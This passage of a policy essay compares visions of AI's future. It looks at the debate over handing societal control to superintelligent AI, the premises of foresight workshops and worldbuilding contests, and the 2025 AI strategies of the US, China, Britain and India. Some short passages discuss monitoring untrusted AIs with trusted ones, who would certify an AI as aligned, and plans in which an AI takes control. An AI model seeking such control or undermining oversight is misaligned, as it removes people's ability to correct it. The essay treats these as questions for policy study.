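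A referendum would answer part of the objection. But voters can normally reverse a decision at a later election, and people born after a permanent handover would never get that chance. A handover that expired after ten years unless voters renewed it would respect their consent better, but a would-be dictator could wait for it to expire. Plan A has a further difficulty, because a government that Chinese citizens cannot vote out would make China's half of the decision.

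### Keeping humans in charge

Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, rejects handing control to AI altogether. *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026) is adapted from a lecture given at Harvard that October and notes that the views are not necessarily OpenAI's. In it, Ball argues that much of the AI industry expects machines to replace humans as the driving force behind society. Ball says people agree on this because they think it is inevitable rather than good.

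Ball's evidence against inevitability comes from the labour market. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), a believer who heard a description of today's AI five or ten years ago would probably have predicted far more unemployment than there is. This is a good reason to doubt precise forecasts like the 8% in Plan A. It is weaker evidence about control, because officials could keep their jobs while relying on AI for almost every decision.

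Ball concedes that competition could prove the argument wrong. If companies run by AI began to outcompete those run by people, "many foundational tenets of liberalism" might have to be abandoned. OpenAI's principles say that human institutions should retain primacy in world affairs, but an institution that insisted on human decisions might lose to one that let AI decide. Ball's position therefore depends on either human institutions staying competitive or laws protecting them.

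Handover could also happen gradually, without anyone voting for it. *Being Against Handoverism* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes an OpenAI employee known online as roon, who observed that organisations end up "giving more of oneself" to AI whatever their original goal. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, wants companies to report to government how much of their AI development they have automated, so that outsiders can see a gradual handover happening.

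The computer scientist Boaz Barak, who wrote *All Watched Over*, has suggested a technical way for humans to stay in control. As Mowshowitz describes it, people would use trustworthy AIs to monitor the others and stay far enough ahead of them to stop any untrustworthy AI from becoming able to endanger the world. This would require a cap on the rate of progress, and Mowshowitz says Barak does not know a good way to set or enforce one. Plan A's joint ceiling is one possible way, so Barak's proposal might work better under that agreement than in the present race.

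Mowshowitz thinks every suggested alternative to handing control to AI is either worse or too unstable to last, except not building superintelligence at all. That exception is close to the indefinite halt that the AI Futures Project considered but did not recommend.

### The dispute among AI executives

In November 2026 the argument became a dispute between companies. Mills reported that rival executives were opposing a view common inside Anthropic, that humanity should surrender some decision-making power to superintelligent AI. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay" with a handover of society. Altman said he wanted people to have "the agency over the future".

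Mills found that some of Amodei's remarks point toward AI control and others toward human control. Amodei has said people will want to turn "life-critical" decisions over to AI, and he has imagined AI systems leading research teams. Mills also cites Amodei's 2024 passage on AI allocating resources. But Amodei has also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they make worse decisions. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that Amodei has often advocated human control in public, and that the company trains its model, Claude, not to undermine human oversight.

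Critics also point to an old Anthropic slide, revealed during litigation, that described a "utopia ruled by god in a box". Mowshowitz dates it to 2023 and doubts that it went through full corporate approval.

Amodei then rejected the accusation himself. Mowshowitz thinks the denial is consistent with Amodei's earlier public statements. Williams doesn't believe it, arguing that it is reasonable to infer from Amodei's writing that he supports handover, and that other Anthropic leaders have been much more explicit.

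Part of the disagreement comes from using the word "handover" for ordinary delegation. A hospital that lets AI choose drug doses can go back to doctors if the results are bad, but a society that gives AI control of its direction might not be able to take it back. Most of the remarks Mills lists concern particular tasks, though the passage on allocating resources comes closer to a real handover.

Anthropic's rivals also benefit commercially if the public associates Anthropic with rule by machines. Mowshowitz suspects that the criticism of Amodei comes largely from OpenAI. Altman and Brockman proposed limits on superintelligence the same month. If OpenAI accepted a way to enforce those limits, they would be better evidence of its commitment to human control than the criticism of Amodei.

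### Who would certify the AI

Alexander would hand control to AI once "we" were satisfied that it was aligned, but Teslo doubts that anyone could determine whether it was. Alexander's "we" could mean the AI's developers, governments or everyone.

In Plan A, AIs do most of the safety research, amounting to tens of billions of researcher-years. If they did 20 billion researcher-years of work and 100,000 human experts spent five years checking it, each expert would have to cover 40,000 years of research for every year of checking. So the experts would need AIs to pick out what was important, and those AIs might have the same flaw the experts were looking for.

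*AI 2040: Plan A* offers partial answers. AIs from different companies and countries would check one another, and the early ones would only need to be reliable enough to help build something better. Ideally, researchers would replace today's systems with a more mathematical kind of AI and prove that it was aligned. Checking a proof can be much easier than finding one, so people would not have to redo all the research. But the proof would only show that the AI met a formal definition of alignment, and people would still have to decide whether such an AI was fit to rule.

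Every possible certifier also has a weakness. The company that built the AI understands it best but would gain from approving it. A government might call an AI "aligned" because it was loyal to that government. Voters have the best claim to decide, but they would depend on experts and, in this scenario, on AI advisers.

Governments might not apply the same standard, so an AI that passed Beijing's test could fail Washington's. Alexander expects some countries to give AIs their own values and others to leave the choice to companies or individuals, with the AIs then bargaining over any conflicts. Technical skill would not be enough either, since an AI in charge would face moral questions that people have never settled. "AI 2040: Plan A" accepts that making AI good enough at philosophy may be very difficult and may not happen by default.

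### The codes for Plan A

| Assumption | *AI 2040: Plan A* |
|---|---|
| Benevolent developer | Argued for: an AI eventually takes control, after years of research into making it trustworthy |
| Cooperative government, at home | Stated as a condition: America makes only good choices |
| Cooperative government, abroad | Argued for: China would gain from a tie, and inspectors could detect most cheating |
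| Voluntary redistribution | Stated as a condition: America and China share wealth with countries that cannot compel them to |

The first code treats the AI as the controller. If the plan stopped before the handover, the code would be "not needed", because inspections and the capability ceiling would restrain the companies.

The second could be coded "argued for" from the 2030s onwards, when the plan expects AI advisers to improve political decisions. But the agreement with China comes before then, and AI 2040: Plan A simply assumes a president wise enough to propose it. The last code would be "not needed" if the plan covered only Americans, whose dividend comes from their own government.

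## Foresight workshops and the rules they give participants

The small team that wrote *AI 2040: Plan A*, which Astral Codex Ten calls a "wish list", also chose its premises. In a foresight workshop, the organisers choose the premises and the participants imagine the rest. The organisers write a brief that sets the date, the state of the technology and anything else participants must take as given.

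The instructions given to workshop participants can settle who controls AI before anyone starts imagining a future. If the organisers rule out a war between great powers, every team will describe a world without one, so their agreement is not evidence of how likely peace is.

### The World Economic Forum on work

In April 2020 the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the businessman Charles-Edouard Bouée started a project called Positive AI Economic Futures. Both sat on the World Economic Forum's Global AI Council. Over 150 people took part online. They included the science fiction writers Madeline Ashby and Ken Liu and the economist Daron Acemoglu, according to an overview in the European Business Review. Russell and the economist Daniel Susskind led the resulting report, which came out in 2021.

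The project started from forecasts that machines will eventually do almost every task better than people. The World Economic Forum worried that this could increase inequality and take away people's sense of purpose. Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government lists some of the workshops' questions, including "What could a positive AI future look like?" and what "economic arrangements" it would need. After the workshops, the organisers interviewed 14 economists about the opportunities and problems that greater automation might bring.

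These questions prompt people to design taxes, jobs and benefits. A participant could answer all of them without mentioning who controls the machines, although the questions don't rule out raising the issue.

Participants disagreed about whether people would still need paid work, and Russell and Susskind describe six possible futures. In the first, AI has made the world economy ten times larger, and measures such as a global tax regime spread the gains. In another, large companies develop AI for humanity's benefit without holding too much power, helped by new ownership structures and stronger competition law. The other four are about adaptable labour markets, AI designed to increase demand for workers, more fulfilling jobs, and a life of unpaid but meaningful activity on a basic income.

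Control of AI companies appears as one of six options, although most of the others depend on it. A global tax regime, for example, works only if governments can still tax AI companies.

### A trial run in 2019

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce the risks of AI, wrote much more detailed briefs. It held its first worldbuilding event, the Augmented Intelligence Summit, in 2019 with roughly 40 to 50 people. Worldbuilding means inventing a consistent setting for a story, including its politics, economy and technology.

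The brief for that event, the Future of Life Institute's *Introduction to Earth 2045* (2019), describes American, European and Chinese spheres of influence. Each has a system of AI services far more capable than any human but under human control. Together these systems have a monopoly on nuclear weapons, keep to agreements that each side can verify, and prevent anyone else from building a rival superintelligence.

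The brief also sets a rule for sharing AI profits. Under a "Windfall Clause", AI companies agree to donate part of any profits above a very high level. In the scenario, all the major American and British AI groups have signed by 2025, and the first company has to pay in 2033. The money goes to a trust in which every person on Earth holds one share.

By 2044 the trust stands at 20% of global GDP, in a world economy ten times larger than in 2019. That share would be around $175 trillion. The timeline is unclear about whether this is the trust's annual payout or its total size. If it is the annual payout, each of about 9.5 billion people would get roughly $18,000 a year. If it is the total size and the trust pays out 4% a year, each person would get about $740 a year.

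This is the clearest example of the voluntary-redistribution assumption, with dates. The strongest point in its favour is that the companies sign eight years before any of them owes anything, and a company may find it easier to promise a share of profits it doesn't expect to make. But the brief gives no reason why every major company would sign. It describes its assumptions as "not predictions, nor necessarily goals", and it invited participants to debate the timeline and add to it.

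### The contest's ground rules

The Future of Life Institute opened a public worldbuilding contest in January 2022, with prizes of up to $100,000. According to its *Worldbuilding competition*, 144 teams totaling 352 people from 44 countries entered, and the judges chose 20 finalists.

Each team had to describe the year 2045. It submitted a timeline with two events and one statistic for every year, two short stories about a day in someone's life, answers to a set of questions, and a piece of art, music or video. There were seven ground rules. By 2045, artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the organisers defined as AI at least as good as a human at every task, had existed for at least five years and was transforming one sector after another. India, Africa and South America were becoming major players. Three other rules concerned politics:

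- "The US, EU and China have managed a steady, if uneasy, power equilibrium."
- The world still has problems, but it has been through "no major wars or other global catastrophes".
- The world "is not dystopian", and its future looks bright.

These rules fix certain results and leave entrants to explain them. Unlike the 2019 brief, they do not mention a Windfall Clause or specify who owns the AI. In the Future of Life Institute's *Anthony Aguirre and Anna Yelizarova on FLI’s Worldbuilding Contest* (2022), Aguirre, one of the organisers, says the purpose was for entrants to work out how people had kept control of AGI and which institutions they had needed to do it.

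The rules were also flexible. Aguirre said there would not be one world government in 2045, yet the judges gave a second prize to "Core Central", which the Future of Life Institute describes as a world with a single government and one central AI system.

### Removing one rule from the winning world

First prize went to "To Light", by Mako Yass, a programmer and philosopher from Auckland. In his imagined 2045, drones shaped like doves hand out free medicine that cures most diseases and greatly extends life. Every human has a share of all resources, so wealth is almost perfectly equal, according to the summary in the Future of Life Institute's *Imagine A World* (2023).

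In *Imagine*, a Future of Life Institute podcast interview, Yass explains how the world got there. Researchers learn to read an AI's predictions from its internal workings rather than its answers. They might find, for example, that a new system predicts human extinction within 50 years of its release. Shocked by such a finding, governments and laboratories form a global alliance, which builds a safe AI. That AI produces the medicine and eventually returns control to humanity.

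Without the rule about a balance of power, a scenario could have the United States two years ahead and every government putting its own citizens first.

| Part of "To Light" | Does it still follow? |
|---|---|
| Tests that reveal a dangerous AI | Yes, because a single laboratory could develop and run them |
| A global alliance to build safe AI | No. America might prefer to fix the problem alone, and China might take the warning for a trick to slow it down |
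| Medicine that extends life | Yes, provided America makes its AI safe |
| Free delivery to everyone | No. America could sell the medicine, or withhold it from its rivals |
| Equal shares for every human | No. America could keep most of the resources without anyone's consent |

Most of the science does not depend on good control of the technology, but the alliance and the sharing do. In Amodei's first essay, good control also matters less for finding cures than for getting them to people.

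Putting the rule back does not fully restore the winning world either, because three equally strong powers could divide the world's resources among themselves and leave nothing for everyone else. Giving every human an equal share would also require some further source of generosity, and Yass says he won't claim to know exactly how equal shares would work.

Yass adds that even selfish researchers in the alliance have a reason to test their AI, since none of them wants to be killed by it. This is a good argument of the kind Buchanan wanted, although Yass concedes that such fears do not always affect what an organisation decides. He also imagines people spending almost 90% of their waking hours in virtual reality by 2037, through ordinary-looking glasses. He hopes that researchers who can meet so easily across organisations and borders will find it hard to keep an arms race going. However, a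 government that was winning the race could still forbid its researchers to talk to foreigners.

### Why the organisers wanted rules

The organisers required a good world mainly because people otherwise tend to write about catastrophe. Aguirre said that attempts at utopia in fiction usually go wrong, and that readers are so used to this that it is "almost hard to adjust your thinking". Anna Yelizarova, who organised the contest with him, added that a detailed good future is harder to write than a bad one because the writer needs answers to some of today's most pressing problems.

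This explains why the organisers banned dystopias. They had a different reason for the balance-of-power rule. They wanted to keep the rest of the world familiar so that entrants could concentrate on what AI had changed. That is sensible for a short story, but the distribution of power is one of the things AI seems most likely to change. Amodei, Anthropic and the AI Futures Project all expect a lead in AI to decide which countries dominate.

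The rules also attracted at least one good entrant, Yass, who took part because he had heard people say that nobody could meet the requirements and thought he saw a way to meet them.

Aguirre also credits worldbuilding with practical results. He traces the idea of a "fiduciary" AI assistant, which would have a legal duty to act for its user as a lawyer does for a client, to the 2019 summit, and says it led to two published papers. Such an assistant would help Ana, the tenant whose AI provider changed its terms. But the organisers had already given participants the idea in the summit's brief, which defines these assistants and describes a future in which Europe and America adopt standards for them in 2032. The summit may still have developed the idea further.

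### Two futures chosen in advance

The Foresight Institute, an American nonprofit that supports work on emerging technologies, launched *AI Pathways* in 2025. The project was more a pair of scenarios for 2035, written with outside help, than a workshop. Its launch notices name eight contributors, including Aguirre and Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, and state that there were others.

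The organisers chose both futures themselves because they wanted ideas that people often mention but have "rarely visualized in practical detail". In the Tool AI future, developers build powerful systems that have little ability to act on their own. In the "d/acc" future (short for decentralised or defensive acceleration), many groups develop AI and prioritise technologies that protect people. A Future of Life Institute interview with Beatrice Erkers, who runs the programme behind the scenarios, presents both as alternatives to "the default race toward AGI".

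The exercise assumes that the world leaves the race. It then compares two ways of arranging control, which the contest rules did not do.

Tool AI removes the danger that an AI will pursue its own goals, but an obedient tool does whatever its owner wants, including driving competitors out of business. The interview says this future puts human oversight and democratic control first. Without them, it would rely heavily on the owner's goodwill. In the d/acc future no single owner matters as much, but someone still has to pay for the defences. Companies will sell security software to banks, but they have little reason to monitor new diseases in countries that cannot pay for the monitoring.

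Tool AI also shows how a premise can carry over from one exercise to another. Most AI systems in the 2019 brief were already "tool AIs", and Aguirre helped with both projects. If two visions share an idea because the same person worked on both, they should not count as independent support for it.

The Foresight Institute offers the scenarios for criticism, not as predictions or endorsements. It also worked with the forecasting site Metaculus to publish questions about the main milestones, with $5,000 in prizes for comments. The questions are useful because forecasters can estimate how likely a premise is while other readers debate whether they would want the result.

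### A workshop with almost no rules

*Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (Smith, Patel and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop with a much shorter brief. The organisers told participants: "Imagine it's ten years from now: picture the world you want to live in." Groups of seven to nine people described that world and the role of AI in it. They then used backcasting, working backwards from that future to what would make it possible.

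Seventy-five people registered. The published percentages work out to 41 from universities, 15 from nonprofits, 11 from industry, seven from government and one from a foundation.

Workshop participants imagined a world of shared prosperity and social justice, in which people treat AI as a common resource. They wanted to decentralise power over the development and oversight of AI, and to let communities make real decisions instead of offering them token consultation. Their proposals included publicly owned computing power, "public option" AI systems, and laws requiring companies to open their models or at least let researchers examine them.

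Nobody told participants to assume a balance of power or to avoid catastrophe, yet their visions were hopeful. This suggests that asking people what they want may be enough to stop them from writing dystopias. But the comparison with the contest is rough, because these participants did not have to explain, year by year, how the world would reach the future they described.

The choice of participants helped steer the answers, much as a brief does. The organisers looked for people with experience of open-source software, or of AI's effects on fairness, human rights and the environment. The funders included Mozilla, which makes the open-source browser Firefox. If the same question had gone to 75 executives of AI companies, they might not have asked for AI companies to have less power. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that most participants were based in the United States, that the selection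 may have biased the findings, and that the results do not represent any wider population.

The groups agreed less when they moved from what they wanted to how to get it. One group wrote both that openness "is not voluntary; it is compulsory" and that systems should be "closed when necessary to protect socially marginalized communities". Other proposals included legal protection for developers who release open models and developer liability for foreseeable harm.

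Smith and colleagues treat these conflicts as differences in values that the participants did not need to resolve, but the conflicts matter a great deal for the question of control. Somebody has to decide when a model is too dangerous to publish, and somebody has to force unwilling companies to publish the rest. A world with decentralised AI may therefore need a fairly powerful regulator. The organisers deliberately avoided pushing for consensus, which helped expose this problem. If they had asked for a single agreed statement, a phrase like "responsible openness" might have hidden the contradiction.

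### Treating control as a variable

An organiser can also vary the assumption about who controls AI. *The future of AI*, from the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, sets out five scenarios with two endings each. The scenarios differ mainly in whether AI progress is fast or gradual and whether one dominant actor or several competitors develop the most advanced systems.

In the scenario "Plateau", progress slows and small, cheap models spread widely. In one ending, people adapt comfortably. In the other, hackers remove the safeguards from a powerful open model, cyberattacks multiply, and America, Europe and China ban the publication of large models. In "Big AI", a few firms take over the market, and one ending raises the possibility that even governments cannot challenge them.

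A policy-maker can test a proposal against both the "Plateau" and "Big AI" scenarios. A ban on publishing large models would help against the hackers in "Plateau", but it would strengthen the firms that already dominate in "Big AI". Someone who read only a single vision in which control has gone well would not see this conflict.

The method still involves choices about what to leave out. The Centre for Future Generations began with 25 factors and reduced them to nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether one developer is at least a year ahead. These questions allow 512 combinations of answers. The team discarded those it considered inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, and grouped the rest into about ten types. Rejecting a single pair of answers, such as an arms race without automated AI research, removes 128 combinations.

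One discarded possibility was a world with powerful open models and no large-scale misuse. The team left it out because misuse seemed more relevant to policy and it wanted a manageable number of scenarios, not because it thought such a world was unlikely. But that world is close to what participants in the openness workshop hoped for, so a policy-maker who used only these scenarios would never test a proposal against it.

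Scenarios help governments prepare and visions help people decide what to aim for, but the two exercises could be combined quite easily. The contest's organisers could have told half of their 144 teams to assume a balance of power and the other half to assume a single dominant country, then asked every team to describe a world worth living in. Institutions that appeared in both groups' good futures would have been promising candidates for policy.

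### The codes for the four exercises

The codes for the contest cover its ground rules and "To Light" together. The codes for the World Economic Forum cover the six futures as a set, and the codes for *AI Pathways* cover the premises of its two scenarios.

| Assumption | Positive AI Economic Futures, 2021 | Worldbuilding contest, 2022 | *AI Pathways*, 2025 | Openness workshop, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
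| Benevolent developer | Stated as a condition: companies choose to develop AI that benefits humanity | Argued for: researchers fear their own AI and test it before release | Not needed: democratic control or a large number of developers restrains each company | Not needed: the law would compel companies to open their models |
| Cooperative government, at home | Stated as a condition: governments pay for retraining and strengthen competition law | Stated as a condition: governments fund safety research on a vast scale | Stated as a condition: democratic institutions oversee AI | Stated as a condition: governments pass the laws and build public computing power |
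| Cooperative government, abroad | Stated as a condition: countries set up a global tax regime | Stated as a condition: the rules require a balance of power and no major wars | Not coded | Stated as a condition: governments and regions share data and computing power |
| Voluntary redistribution | Not needed: taxes and a basic income share the gains | Stated as a condition: every human gets an equal share | Not coded | Left unsaid: prosperity is shared, but the proposals mostly concern access to AI, not income |

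*AI Pathways* has no code for two of the assumptions, and is excluded from their counts, because its premises do not specify how rival countries would leave the race or who would receive the income from AI.

The contest's third code would be "argued for" if it applied only to "To Light", since Yass gives reasons why rivals might form an alliance. But he did not have to explain why the rivals were evenly matched or had avoided war for 23 years, because the organisers had already decided both.

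## National strategies of the United States, China, Britain and India

A government that publishes its own vision of AI can pay for it, change laws to suit it and press other countries to go along. The organisers of a foresight workshop can ask participants to assume a cooperative government, but they cannot ensure that there will be one.

Four governments published such strategies in 2025, in rather different kinds of document.

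- The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), from July, gives federal agencies a long list of tasks.
- The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025) came out three days later and appeals to other countries. For policy at home, the State Council (2025), China's cabinet, issued its "AI Plus" instructions in August.
- The UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025), from January, contains 50 recommendations by Matt Clifford, a technology investor whom the science secretary had asked for a plan.
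- MeitY's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025) came in November from India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology, and mainly concern how to govern AI.

These strategies assume different roles for the state. The American government sees itself as a leader whose allies adopt its technology, while the Chinese government presents itself as a convenor of equal nations. The British government expects to buy from and host AI companies, many of them foreign. India also hosts companies but puts more emphasis on infrastructure that everyone can share.

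### America as a leader with allies

The White House promises Americans "a new golden age of human flourishing", in which AI will help them find new materials, drugs and sources of energy, and read ancient scrolls. It says this depends on America winning a race, because whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's standards and gain the economic and military benefits.

In America's AI Action Plan, the White House assumes that private companies will build and own AI systems and that the government's main job is to avoid hindering them. It tells agencies to find and repeal rules that slow AI down. When agencies award AI funding, they should consider whether a state's AI laws would make the money less effective. The plan leaves developers to decide whether to publish their models' weights.

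As a buyer, the government would keep some power over companies. It would buy language models only from developers who keep them "free from top-down ideological bias". The armed forces would also negotiate agreements for priority access to computing power in a national emergency. Officials would test the most capable models for national security risks "in partnership with" their developers, but the plan does not let them stop a release.

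A terrorist could use synthetic DNA to make a pathogen, so the White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025, AGORA's online copy) would require research institutions that take federal money to buy it from suppliers that screen orders and customers. The government would enforce this "rather than relying on voluntary attestation". The plan proposes nothing comparable for the developers of an AI that could help design the pathogen.

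The foreign policy assumes that America leads a group of allies. America would export its whole range of AI technology, from chips to applications, to any country willing to join its "AI alliance". Groups of companies would propose packages, and the Commerce Department would choose among them and help arrange the deals. In return, allies should copy American export controls and not "backfill", which means selling adversaries the products that American companies are not allowed to sell them.

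Allies that supply goods blocked by American export controls could face secondary tariffs, which penalise a country for its trade with another. America could also use its Foreign Direct Product Rule, which extends these controls to certain goods that foreign companies make with American technology. Amodei's proposed coalition of democracies would use similar incentives and penalties, but the White House does not require its partners to be democracies.

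The White House warns in its AI plan that if America doesn't export enough of its technology, its allies may come to depend on an adversary's. Allies could also become dependent on America by buying everything from it. The plan gives them no say in how American companies train their models or when those companies withdraw them.

### Will AI complement workers?

The White House says AI will improve Americans' lives by complementing their work, "not replacing it". The negation test here is to suppose that employers and AI developers do whatever pays best.

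If a new AI system lets 60 claims clerks do the work of 100, an insurer with 100 clerks will keep them all only if it gets about two-thirds more business. Otherwise an ordinary company will lay off up to 40 of them, and nothing in the plan would discourage it. Developers would also have good reason to sell software that replaces clerks, since the saving on wages is a strong selling point.

Trump's AI plan would fund "rapid retraining" for people who lose their jobs to AI, so some job losses were evidently expected. *Trump's Plan for AI*, published by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the measures for workers as mainly AI literacy programmes and continuous study of AI's effects on jobs. Neither creates jobs, although building data centres would employ electricians and air-conditioning technicians.

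The White House promises a higher standard of living for "all Americans", but it proposes no tax or payment that would pass on the gains to those who do not find new work. Economic growth might create enough new work without any employer's goodwill, as it has after many earlier inventions, but the White House gives no reason to expect this to happen again.

### China as a convenor of equals

The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs promises an "intelligent future for all", which it says is possible only through global solidarity. It wants the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI, and supports a new UN scientific panel and a new, regular UN dialogue between governments. It says leading AI countries should help poorer ones by building infrastructure, setting up joint laboratories and training people.

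On the day the plan came out, Premier Li Qiang also proposed a global AI cooperation organisation. According to *China proposes new global AI cooperation organisation*, a news report, Li wanted every country and company to have equal rights to use AI. Shanghai Municipal Government's *Key global AI governance initiatives unveiled at WAIC 2025* (2025) adds that the same conference launched a governance centre to help develop widely accepted rules.

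If nations are equals, the natural place to make rules is a body in which each has a vote. Such a body also suits China, which has many friends among developing nations and is behind in the technology. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* puts China's best models several months or more behind America's, and says that American export controls limit Chinese laboratories' access to computing power. When China calls on everyone to "reduce and remove technology barriers", it is asking for something it badly needs. America prefers an alliance under its own leadership, which suits it equally well because it is ahead.

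The plan repeatedly calls for respect for national sovereignty. This protects a small country from having a large one dictate its AI policy. It also protects a government that uses AI to watch its own citizens, because other governments would have less standing to object.

### What "AI Plus" adds at home

Under the State Council's instructions, more than 70% of the relevant market should have adopted AI agents and a new generation of smart devices by 2027, and more than 90% by 2030. China should have a fully "intelligent economy" by 2035.

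Companies such as Alibaba build many of the systems, but the State Council has more ways to direct them than the White House claims for itself. It plans to use government investment, purchasing, security assessments and official filings. It tells ministries and provinces to uphold the Communist Party's leadership throughout. The Party therefore has final authority over what the most capable systems do, and the instructions name nobody who could overrule it. They also call for using AI in public security and in governing cyberspace, where citizens might most want an independent check.

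The State Council takes the threat to jobs more seriously than the phrase "complementing, not replacing" suggests. It wants officials to use AI to assess which jobs are at risk, and to steer innovation towards fields that create many new jobs. It also favours using AI agents for dangerous work and for jobs that employers cannot fill.

China's "AI Plus" plan promises that "all people" will share in the benefits of AI, but does not explain how they would receive an income from it. Widespread adoption would not by itself provide one. A farmer who uses an AI phone to diagnose a crop disease counts towards the plan's 90% adoption target and may well gain from a better harvest, but most of the profit from the software goes to its owner.

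A later manufacturing policy, translated by CSET, calls for factories to make deep use of three to five general-purpose models, so these models could have few owners.

### Is AI an international public good?

Both Chinese documents describe AI as an "international public good". Economists call something a public good if one person can use it without leaving less for others and nobody can stop others from using it. The usual example is the light from a lighthouse.

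Published model weights come close to being a public good. A hospital in Kenya can run a Chinese model without slowing down a hospital in Peru that runs the same model, and the developer cannot take the file back. Computing power is different, because a chip working for one hospital cannot work for another at the same time, and the chip's owner can refuse both hospitals.

Even if every government served only its own citizens, Chinese companies might still publish model weights, because doing so wins them users abroad. The State Council also wants to reward contributions to open-source AI. Poor countries would therefore keep part of what China's plan promises them. But data centres and training cost money every year, so China would have much more reason to provide them to countries with valuable minerals, large markets or useful votes at the UN than to others.

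The plan "encourages" leading countries to help but does not require any of them to contribute. It also limits the free flow of technology to "non-sensitive" resources, and each exporting government would decide what is sensitive.

Shanghai Municipal Government's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026) describes an action plan in eight areas, including data, computing power and open-source development. Several Chinese government departments issued the plan jointly, so unlike the 2025 plan, it has the backing of ministries with domestic responsibilities.

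### Britain as a customer and a host

Clifford wants Britain to be "an AI maker, not an AI taker", but in much of the plan he accepts that others will own what Britain uses. In the foreword, Peter Kyle, then science secretary, names Google DeepMind, Arm and Wayve as pioneering companies based in Britain. Google's parent company owns DeepMind, and the Japanese investor SoftBank owns most of Arm.

The UK government's plan divides the computing power Britain needs by who controls it. The public sector would own or allocate "sovereign" capacity and could direct it to national priorities, or use it to keep essential services running if the market failed. Private companies would own "domestic" capacity in Britain. Britain would get access to "international" capacity through agreements with like-minded countries. The plan says the sovereign part will almost certainly be the smallest.

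Clifford recommends expanding the state's computing capacity at least 20-fold by 2030, or about 82% a year for five years. Even this may not increase the state's share of the total, since demand is also rising quickly and, as Clifford says, Britain must "run to stand still".

Matt Clifford's AI Opportunities Action Plan treats Britain as both a host for AI companies and a customer for their products. To attract companies, it proposes AI Growth Zones, where those that build data centres would get faster planning decisions and a quicker supply of power. It also recommends that the government reform procurement and use its spending to shape the market. Both roles give Britain some influence over companies, but companies can build elsewhere if its terms are too demanding, and a hospital that relies on one supplier's AI cannot easily refuse to renew the contract.

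Clifford recognises the weakness of this position. He argues that a stake in advanced AI could decide whether Britain helps to shape the technology or sees decisions about it "made entirely outside our borders". His last recommendation, quoted in Computer Weekly's *The AI Opportunities Action Plan is recommended reading*, is a new unit called UK Sovereign AI, with a mandate to maximise Britain's stake. The law firm Wiggin says the unit would set up joint ventures and spin out companies. In a statement published by the UK Parliament, a minister compares the unit's intended agility to that of the Vaccines Task Force, which bought Britain's Covid vaccines.

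The UK government's January 2026 progress report, *AI Opportunities Action Plan*, gives the unit up to £500 million. According to Brookings, Alibaba alone plans to invest over $53 billion in AI in three years, dozens of times as much. Britain's money could make a real difference to a start-up, but it is unlikely to buy much influence over a leading developer.

### Does the growth reach the public?

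Britain has the clearest way of passing on at least some of the gains. When the National Health Service buys a good AI system, patients benefit without paying for it. The UK government reports that by January 2026 AI was helping to read a third of the service's chest X-rays, or 2.4 million scans. The government also planned AI tutoring tools that could reach up to 450,000 children from poorer families.

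In the original plan, Kyle makes the larger claim that AI will drive the growth on which people's prosperity and public services depend. If AI companies kept everything the law lets them keep, a data centre in Wales would still employ some local people, but not many. According to the progress report, the first five Growth Zones account for £28.2 billion of investment and more than 15,000 jobs, or nearly £1.9 million per job. Some of that money would immediately go abroad to pay for imported chips, and a foreign owner might book its profits elsewhere.

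The claim is more plausible if most of the growth comes from using AI rather than owning it. A British engineering firm that uses AI to design bridges faster pays its wages and taxes in Britain, whoever owns the AI. Public services would then gain if the government taxed the extra income and spent it on them, so Clifford's plan relies more on the decisions of future chancellors than on the generosity of AI companies.

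The government met 38 of the 50 commitments in the first year. Liz Kendall, Kyle's successor, also broadened the promise, writing of a future that works for everyone, "not just a few at the top". To that end, ministers raised their target for teaching AI skills to 10 million workers by 2030 and set up a Future of Work Unit to study AI's effect on jobs. The unit advises on when to introduce new policies, but the report does not propose a tax or payment to support people whom training fails to help.

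### India and shared infrastructure

India's government links AI to Viksit Bharat 2047, its goal of making India a developed country by the centenary of independence. The Press Information Bureau (2026) says India wants to build the "full AI stack", meaning everything from computing power to applications, based on democratisation and inclusion.

India has already built infrastructure that many companies can use, which is one way to include people. Aadhaar gives residents a digital identity, and UPI lets them send money between banks through competing apps. The government applies the same idea to computing power through its national AI programme, the IndiaAI Mission, by subsidising it for start-ups and researchers.

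Shared infrastructure makes citizens less dependent on any one company. A small developer can rent chips cheaply and reach customers through a common system without a technology giant's permission. But everyone becomes more dependent on whoever runs the shared system, and a government that runs it can cut a person off from every service connected to it.

India's rules for companies are light. *MeitY releases Guidelines on AI Governance* (2025), by the Indian law firm AZB & Partners, describes new institutions, voluntary measures and "techno-legal" instruments, which build compliance into the technology. BOOM's *MeitY Unveils India's AI Governance Guidelines* says the IT ministry would rely on existing laws, and that a draft from January 2025 had promoted self-regulation. LexisNexis' *India's new AI governance guidelines push hands-off approach* (2025) says that draft changed substantially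 before the final version, which still favoured a light touch.

One of the seven principles, or sutras, in India's AI governance guidelines is "Innovation over Restraint". At the launch, the government's chief scientific adviser, Ajay Kumar Sood, summed up the spirit of the framework as "Do No Harm", according to News On AIR's *MeitY Unveils India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025). A company deciding whether to release a useful product now or spend six months checking it for bias would make opposite choices depending on which slogan it followed.

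In the foreword, the ministry's secretary, S. Krishnan, says the guidelines turn India's commitment to inclusion into practical measures that prevent algorithmic bias and protect vulnerable groups. But a lender's AI might wrongly reject many women because they have never borrowed from a bank. The lender would have to pay for better data to correct this, and small loans to new customers might earn very little. An ordinary lender would correct the system if the law required it or the new customers were profitable enough. India has no general law against discrimination by private companies, so if neither condition held, the women's protection would depend on the lender choosing to follow voluntary guidance.

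India's guidelines recommend a governance group, an expert committee and an AI Safety Institute. These bodies could find such a problem and propose a law, which would reduce the reliance on goodwill. India appealed to other countries mostly through a separate event, the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026.

### The same policy for different reasons

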